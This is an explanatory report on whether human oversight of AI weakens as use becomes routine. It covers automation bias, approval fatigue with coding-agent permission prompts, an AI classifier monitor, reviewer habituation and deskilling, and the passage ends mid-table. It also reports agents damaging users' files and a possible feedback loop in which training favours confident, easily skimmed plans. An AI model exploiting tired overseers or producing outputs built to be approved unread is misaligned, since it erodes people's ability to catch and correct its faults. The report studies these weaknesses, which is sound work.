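# Does human oversight of AI become harder to sustain as AI enters daily life?

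## What does it mean to oversee an AI system, and what changes when its use becomes routine?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people monitor the system and can correct it, override it, restrict its use or stop it. Engineers and psychologists studied much the same task in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production for decades before chatbots came into use. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, to address the risks that remain after technical safeguards are applied. It is unclear whether people can sustain this oversight once AI is no longer a novelty they watch closely and they use it at work and at home without much thought.

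Users, employers, developers and public authorities all oversee AI systems. A user reads a chatbot's draft of an e-mail before sending it. An employer decides which tools staff may use, for what, and who reviews the results. A developer monitors how its system behaves across many users and can retrain or withdraw it. A public authority sets rules and, where the law allows, orders a company to change or stop a system. These overseers have different information. A user can tell that one answer is wrong but not that the same error appeared in ten thousand other conversations. The developer may see that pattern without knowing whether any single answer did harm.

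A person is "in the loop" when the system needs their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when it acts without approval while they watch and step in if needed. OpenAI's "dots" involve both kinds of oversight. Dots are personal AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps without instructions for each one. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can pay for purchases, but the user confirms every payment and so is in the loop. The dot also starts work unprompted and browses websites on a remote computer. The app shows its current tasks, so a user who checks the app is at best on the loop for this work.

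Having a person in the loop or on the loop guarantees little. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that a person in the loop may be only a formality in a process that is really automated, and that a person on the loop cannot help when harm happens faster than anyone can react. They also propose reserving "oversight" for review after the fact and for decisions by management or government, and calling real-time intervention "control". The distinction is fair, but the wider sense of "oversight" better suits the question here, which is whether anyone notices a fault and can act on it, at whatever speed.

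### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions, all of which a person must meet for their oversight to reduce risk.

- Causal power: the person can make a difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation. A stop button that doesn't work doesn't count.
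- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone whose job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and who finds it so dull that the mind wanders however hard they try.
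- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions system may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to push down applicants of colour.

On this account, oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer who lacks one of them isn't responsible for the failure, even if their job description assigns them that responsibility.

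Overseers can still stop an AI system once its use becomes routine, so oversight can look intact on paper after it has become ineffective. If routine use weakens oversight, it does so through the other three conditions. A bored overseer loses attention, one who is out of practice loses knowledge, and one who has never seen the system fail may stop caring whether it does.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), whose group overlaps with the earlier one, also consider the organisation around the overseer. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, often shared by several people, and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They divide the work into at least three layers, with examples from medicine. In real time, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. At the systemic level, a designer checks many cases for signs that the system's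 performance is drifting, and retrains it. At the compliance level, a hospital officer uses patients' reports to demand a change. One person can hold two roles, as when a radiologist both uses the tool and corrects it.

The framework also divides the overseer's job into parts that can fail separately. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and intervening must not be too burdensome. In one of the framework's four worked cases, on hiring, writing down the roles exposed a risk that neither of two officially designated overseers would take responsibility. The framework is supported by argument and by these cases, but not by a measured fall in harm. Its most important claim for everyday use is that oversight "does not arise incidentally", so somebody has to assign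 it.

### How routine AI use has become

An AI system is embedded when people use it routinely and by default, and when other work or habits have come to rely on it. No statistic measures this directly, and the closest substitute is the number of users. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026, according to the company disclosures listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, as Mediasat reports, and OpenAI had turned dots on by default for its large business customers.

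The best series on firms' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share of employer businesses that said yes was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Census figures reproduced by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. These figures are consistent with the range of 17% to 20% for December to May in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI use is much more common in large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages six surveys to October and gets 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, against 23.3% for those with one to four. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 52.1% of large firms used AI in 2025,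 against 20.3% of all firms, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

Early October is the last reading in the American series before a wording change complicated comparisons. Following a presidential order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question, and the share of firms answering that they did not know jumped from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable either, because until then the bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services.

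All of this measures breadth. On depth, the evidence points the other way:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years.
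- Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme, so not a representative group. 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports.
- In 65% of the business uses described in Census survey slides on the National Academies website, AI covered only one to three of a worker's tasks.

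So many firms use AI, but few depend on it yet. This supports the view that the alarm is premature. However, the executives described their own habits, not those of their staff, and they did so early in 2026, before several months of steady growth in the Census figures. The Goldman survey also found that about 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. If oversight must be explicitly assigned, most of these firms had not taken the first step towards it.

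### Counting the faults that nobody catches

People who say that oversight is getting harder often run three changes together. AI systems become more capable, they produce more, and people come to rely on them. These need separating, because they don't all push the same way. A simple measure keeps them apart:

undetected faults = actions × fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of a system's faults that the overseer detects. Greater capability should lower the fault rate, while greater output raises the number of actions. If reliance makes people check less, it lowers the catch rate. The illustrative numbers below show how these three quantities combine.

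| | New system, closely watched | Routine use, same care | Routine use, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fault rate | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Faults | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Undetected faults | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Between the first and last columns, the system became five times more reliable, but the number of faults that slipped through rose from 4 to 14. The increase in volume alone would have doubled the number to 8, even with the gain in reliability. The drop in checking accounts for the other 6. To get back to 4, the overseers would have had to catch 80% of the faults, a higher share than they caught at the start, across ten times as much material.

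The same table also shows that undetected faults per action fell from 4 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, so someone who asks the system one question is safer than before. But the total number of undetected faults rose, which leaves a company or country exposed to all of them worse off, at least if a typical fault does as much harm as it used to. Much of the disagreement about oversight arises because some people are thinking of the rate and others of the total.

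The measure counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one fault each, and it doesn't show whether anyone corrects the faults that are detected. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough metric that goes further: coverage × detection × remediation. Here, coverage is the share of actions that anyone reviews, detection is the share of faults in those actions that reviewers spot, and remediation is the share of detected faults that someone corrects. If reviewers look at half the actions and spot 60% of the faults in that half, they catch 30% of all faults, provided the faults are spread evenly.

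The three terms are also not independent. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, is especially likely when a system performs well. A lower fault rate may therefore also lower the catch rate. How much it does so is an empirical question, and the answer affects the whole dispute.

### The argument in five steps

There are five separate arguments that oversight becomes harder to sustain as AI becomes routine, so a critic has to answer each of them.

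1. Attention falls. People check a system less when it has usually been right. Sterz and colleagues regard this as partly rational, since a person with a reliable tool has better things to look at, and if nothing bad follows, carelessness becomes a habit. Opponents deny that the decline is inevitable. The same paper cites studies in which operators did catch machine errors, and suggests training people on deliberate faults, though it concedes that the benefits of such measures look inconsistent.

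2. Skills fade. An overseer has to know the subject to see that a diagnosis is wrong, and people who hand the work to a machine get less practice at it. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma: using AI may wear away the expertise needed to oversee it. The reply is that employers can pay for training, and that present use is mostly too light to matter. An executive who spends an hour and a half a week with AI has the rest of the week to stay in practice.

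3. Volume outruns review. Reading takes human time and producing text or code hardly does. Those who reject this step say that people need not read everything. A system can offer a set of possible answers and hand the case to a person only when the set contains more than one, a method that Sterz and colleagues describe, or a second AI system can do the checking. Manheim and Homewood add that no human has ever supervised a car's fuel injection in real time. Engineers set its limits in advance. That works where they can specify the limits, which is much harder for a system that writes software or gives advice.

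4. Private use has no assigned overseer. In a hospital someone holds the job. At home nobody does, and the user who asks for advice is often the person least able to judge it. Opponents answer that users have the strongest reason to be careful, and that plenty of private use needs no overseer at all. Manheim and Homewood's example is AI Dungeon, a game in which AI models write the story, although they warn that developers find it easy to plead harmlessness.

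5. Dependence raises the cost of stopping. This step concerns what happens after someone has noticed a fault, so the formula above doesn't capture it. The off switch still works, and in the terms of Sterz and colleagues a costly option is a real one. But Gaube and colleagues count cost among the things that decide whether an intervention is feasible, and an overseer who would halt half the firm's work may well hesitate. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed give opponents their answer: if nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity, most of their firms could presumably give AI up without much pain. Those same executives expected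 it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the cost of going without it would rise accordingly.

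## Do people check AI less carefully the longer they use it?

The claim that attention falls has been studied the longest of the five steps, starting with radar operators in the Second World War. Recent experiments, mostly with programmers, support the slightly different claim that people miss a large share of faults from the first hour and seem to get worse as a session goes on. Whether they keep getting worse over months is much less certain, because the researchers who followed users for that long had no count of the faults users missed.

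### Why attention fails

Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers errors of omission and of commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a tumour that the software left unmarked, and an error of commission by ordering a biopsy of a harmless spot because the software marked it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* traces the bias to a human preference for the least mental effort, because accepting an answer is easier than working one out. This explanation doesn't depend on long use of the machine, so automation bias can be at full strength on the first day.

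Complacency means monitoring a machine less because it has usually been right, so it depends on experience with the machine. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions involve a person who monitors an automated system less often than some norm requires and misses or mishandles a failure as a result. Reliable systems make complacency more likely. In one experiment the paper describes, people detected more failures when the system failed more often, though they still did worse than people who did the task by hand. Experts are as prone to complacency as novices. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the worst case as a clinician who is using a generally reliable system while handling several tasks at once near the end of a shift.

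Time on task also matters, however reliable the machine is. Norman Mackworth observed during the war that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause. The leading account, according to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, is that attention is a limited resource that monitoring depletes faster than it recovers. The main rival account is that the mind wanders. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in favour of the depletion account, in which more demanding tasks produced a steeper decline. The vigilance decrement happens within one spell of watching, so on its own it predicts worse monitoring in the last hour of a shift than in the first, but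 not whether monitoring gets worse over many shifts.

People also miss things because those things are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing one from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Searchers who seldom find a target need more evidence before they report one, decide sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Trained people are affected too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and calls it stubborn. In cancer screening and baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso,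 Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, so they are even rarer there than in Wolfe's experiment.

People catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. At Wolfe's miss rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and three of ten at 1% prevalence. The catch rate falls from 93% to 70%, but far fewer targets get through. If AI faults behave like targets in a visual search, a more reliable system still leaves fewer undetected faults than a less reliable one, unless people use it much more (nearly twelve times as much at these rates).

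### The thesis that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent damages the abilities needed to oversee it.

A person using an AI agent has to check its work while pursuing their own goal. The agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, and the user, who wants the work done, reads the requests less and less carefully, a pattern called approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. A user who rarely has to step in loses track of what the system is doing and is least prepared when it fails, an irony of automation that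 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate their systems partly on users' reactions, and a tired user's approval looks the same in the data as an alert user's. Training may therefore come to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less alert. Mitchell and colleagues give no example of this happening.

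The paper supports its argument with a literature review, but some of the evidence is weak. The weaker evidence includes self-reports by programmers and early brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is a different task from overseeing one. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while following a plan of many steps, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to form good habits. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder than judging a search result, but not that people get worse at it with use, which the thesis depends on.

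### What happens to the hundredth permission prompt

Coding agents offer the best test because they so often stop during a task to ask the programmer whether they may run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to these requests. Anthropic develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

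The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

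The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI monitor that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

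The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of testers who refused the dangerous command looks like approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one such command, so the fall compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomly assigned who saw it late. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the gap was there from the start. The fall also took place within single sessions, so it is closer to the decline Mackworth found among radar operators than to the effect of a year of daily use. The larger failure came before fatigue could set in, when 83% of the testers who saw the command early in the session approved it.

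The experiment may make people look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, the testers weren't working on their own code or on real projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Second, Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why its classifier would replace permission prompts by default for most subscribers, so poor results for humans helped its case. But the prompts had been Anthropic's own safeguard until then, so the company was also admitting that its previous default had protected people badly.

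Anthropic adds data on how customers use Claude Code in earnest:

- Users approve 97% of permission prompts. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.
- 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.
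- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands through without asking. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that they let almost anything through.

The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because if 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The rejected plans are more informative, because they show the same users saying no when they care about the question and can understand it. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt often shows a line of code whose effect the user can't see.

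*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. For example, a prompt asking to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because the reports cover only cases of damage, they can't show how often automatic approval causes no damage.

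In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers themselves said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, especially under deadline. The paper sensibly warns that a long run of approvals is not proof of trust, because it may reflect fatigue and hurry.

People who carefully check one part of an AI's work don't necessarily check the rest. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the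 danger isn't enough to make people check. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but a one-off survey can't show whether that explains the difference, and the sample, drawn from LinkedIn and a paid panel, wasn't representative.

### Months of use

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to see whether checking declines with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who regularly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. An agent proposes a change, and a human reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

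Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an early and a late half. Between the two halves, approvals of AI-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Written comments fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates went up for 52% of reviewers, went down for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply grown more lenient in general.

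People reviewed AI code differently as they gained experience with it. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. That argument is weak, because reviewers with good reason to trust a source will inspect it less, and those who find fewer faults will have less to comment on, however closely they read. Approvals would rise and comments would fall under either explanation.

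A better argument is that approval rose with each reviewer's own experience rather than with the date. If the agents had simply improved, approval should have risen with the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects. Yu and colleagues concede that they have no measure of the code's quality, and that if it improved, the rising approvals could be rational.

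The main evidence against a simple decline comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share passes 40%. If approving prompts were the only form of oversight, that would be a collapse. But users can also interrupt Claude while it works, and experienced users do this more: they step in during about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working to the moment it stops.)

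Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which users move with experience from approving each action to monitoring the AI and stepping in only when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to oversee software, because users can run the result and see whether it works. It is consistent with users rejecting 39% of plans, and with the testers' performance, since people who refuse only one dangerous command in seven lose little protection by giving up the approval prompts.

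It's unclear how reassuring the interruptions are. Anthropic suggests two other explanations for the shift in a footnote. The product starts everyone on manual approval by default, so part of the shift may be people changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input. The reasons for interrupting don't suggest that users were watching for danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, also considered the change small, reporting in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

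Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff presumably intervened less because they needed to less. Interruptions can therefore rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and counting them doesn't measure what share of errors people catch. The count does rule out the most extreme version of the claim, that experienced users have stopped paying attention altogether.

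Outside programming, very little research follows the same people over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, and their ratings of their own over-reliance also rose, while both their positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened. The study measured how reliant people felt, not how carefully they checked AI's output, but its results are consistent with people relying on AI more as they think about it less.

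### Checking that finds nothing

So far "checking" has mostly meant whether people look at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people find when they do look. They gave 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, six short Python tasks in which a coding agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it contained a defect that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning one that still let the code pass the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

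In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed the fault.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example. In 35 cases they produced output that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and failed to see what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived (79%).

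Average confidence was almost the same whether people had caught the silent defect or missed it, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on users to ask for help when unsure. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happens after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence that a failure makes people careful and a single success undoes the effect, because the second group had only six people and one more catch would have doubled its score. Also, participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round caught 39%. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, the rate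 should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance, or some peculiarity of those six people, probably accounts for part of the drop. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

Two other results from the same experiment suggest that decline is not inevitable. First, after the researchers showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. People checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain. Second, participants who often handed multi-step work to AI agents did no worse at finding defects than those who rarely did. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it should have detected a large one. Python skill did matter, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects and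 advanced programmers 57%.

### A reliable system that goes wrong

A doctor listening to a heart can't test an AI's recommendation the way a programmer can test code by running it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) examined how well medical staff notice that an AI system has begun to fail. They describe the 48 participants in their trial as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

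The system then got worse. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also didn't match the audio, as a further hint that the system was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so participants could be right only by overruling it, and they still did so in more than half the cases. But they would have done better without it. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and these unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout. Their final answers got worse, so some of them were giving up correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's recommendations.

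Most participants did not realise that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Someone can therefore overrule many individual errors without concluding that the system has broken down, which is the conclusion that would lead a hospital to switch it off. Schlicker and colleagues also found that participants' confidence in their own diagnoses dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that people who disagree with a machine they believe to be 96% accurate doubt themselves first.

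Making people commit to their own answer first, a well-known remedy for automation bias, didn't help in this study. In the last block, those who answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation at the start.

The blocks always came in the same order, so the AI's decline coincided with the participants' growing fatigue. Their unaided answers stayed steady, though, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the main cause. Most participants missed the AI's collapse to zero, even though it was far quicker and cruder than most real malfunctions and so might have been easier to notice. The trial shows how slowly people revise their trust in a system with a good reputation, but it didn't last months, and that reputation came from a sentence in the instructions rather than from long use.

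### Is it rational to check less?

Much of this behaviour can be defended on the grounds that it is rational to check a reliable system less, which Sterz and colleagues partly accept. The definition of complacency allows for this, since it means monitoring less than a norm requires, and the norm should fall as the system improves. People also seem to consider how much the work matters. Regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that they checked important work and let trivial work through, and one participant in the programming experiment said that the tasks hadn't felt serious enough to deserve more effort.

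Some invented but plausible numbers show how far the defence reaches. Suppose that a check costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of work for someone paid $60 an hour, and that it catches 90% of faults. Suppose also that a typical undetected fault costs the user $200. The check pays for itself when

fault rate × 0.9 × $200 > $0.50

that is, when the fault rate is above 0.28%, or about one fault in 360 actions. If the system goes wrong once in 1,000 actions, each check costs 50 cents and saves 18 cents on average. The user is right to skip it.

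Now suppose the loss is $20,000 and falls on other people, such as customers whose records leak. Counting everyone's losses, the check is worth its cost if the fault rate is above 0.0028%, or one in 36,000. With one fault in 1,000 actions, each check is worth $18 to the people it protects, but the user still has no financial reason to spend the 50 cents. When the fault rate is between the two thresholds, a user can rationally skip the check and leave others badly exposed. An employer or a regulator would have to give the user a reason to check.

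Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on the share of faults it catches. The table shows the fault rate above which a 50-cent check pays for itself at three catch rates: 40%, roughly the share of silent defects that the programmers resolved; 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused overall; and 5%, the share they refused late in a session.

| Share of faults caught | Loss of $200 | Loss of $20,000 |
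|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28% | 0.0028% |
| 40% | 0.63% | 0.0063% |
| 13.6% | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.05% |

A check is less useful when the person doing it is tired, so the case for not checking at all gets stronger as fatigue grows. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and the users who do this may be judging their own attention fairly. In practice, a glance at a prompt takes less than 30 seconds, which lowers every figure in the table but doesn't change their order.

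A weakness of this defence is that users need the fault rate to decide whether checking is worth the money, and they estimate it from the faults they notice. If a system goes wrong in 0.5% of actions, a user who has only glanced at its work and caught 40% of the faults has seen a fault rate of 0.2%. That is below the threshold of 0.28%, so the user decides that proper checks aren't worth the money. The true rate is above the threshold, but the user can't find this out, because the faults that would correct the estimate are the ones they missed. The programmers who missed silent defects and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 were in this position.

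Fault rates can also change when a developer updates the model or the user moves to a different kind of task, so a level of checking that was sensible last month no longer is. In the heart-sound trial, the decline was drastic and participants had nothing else to attend to, which should have made it easier to notice, but five in eight didn't report noticing it even when asked.

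## Do people lose the skills that checking requires?

The second step of the argument is that routine use of AI leads to deskilling, meaning that people lose a skill or never acquire it because a machine does the work. The evidence that learners fail to acquire skills is better than the evidence that experts lose them, but both come from small studies.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic version of the argument, predates modern AI and is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant partly because they think the operator is unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

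When a process is automated, the operator no longer does the routine work and gets no practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. The swings make it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged the correction.

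Knowledge also fades without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but their skills have weakened from lack of practice.

An operator who only monitors has the same problem, because noticing a fault requires knowing what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge added that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task".

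Bainbridge offered little data, and her point about smooth adjustments matters less for someone reading an AI-written report, but her points about knowledge carry over well. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Experts who are out of practice can regain their skills by practising, but people who never learned have none to regain. An employer that stopped hiring beginners ten years ago can't quickly produce staff with ten years' experience.

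### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened to colonoscopies performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system.

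*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, when the same centres were using AI for other patients. The data covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

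Nobody randomly assigned the doctors or the patients, so the drop may have other causes. The review lists seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors reserved the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the unassisted group would have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after statistical adjustment (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 means no change), but adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution about the result, though it accepts that AI may change how endoscopists behave.

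A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than adenoma detection.

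| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

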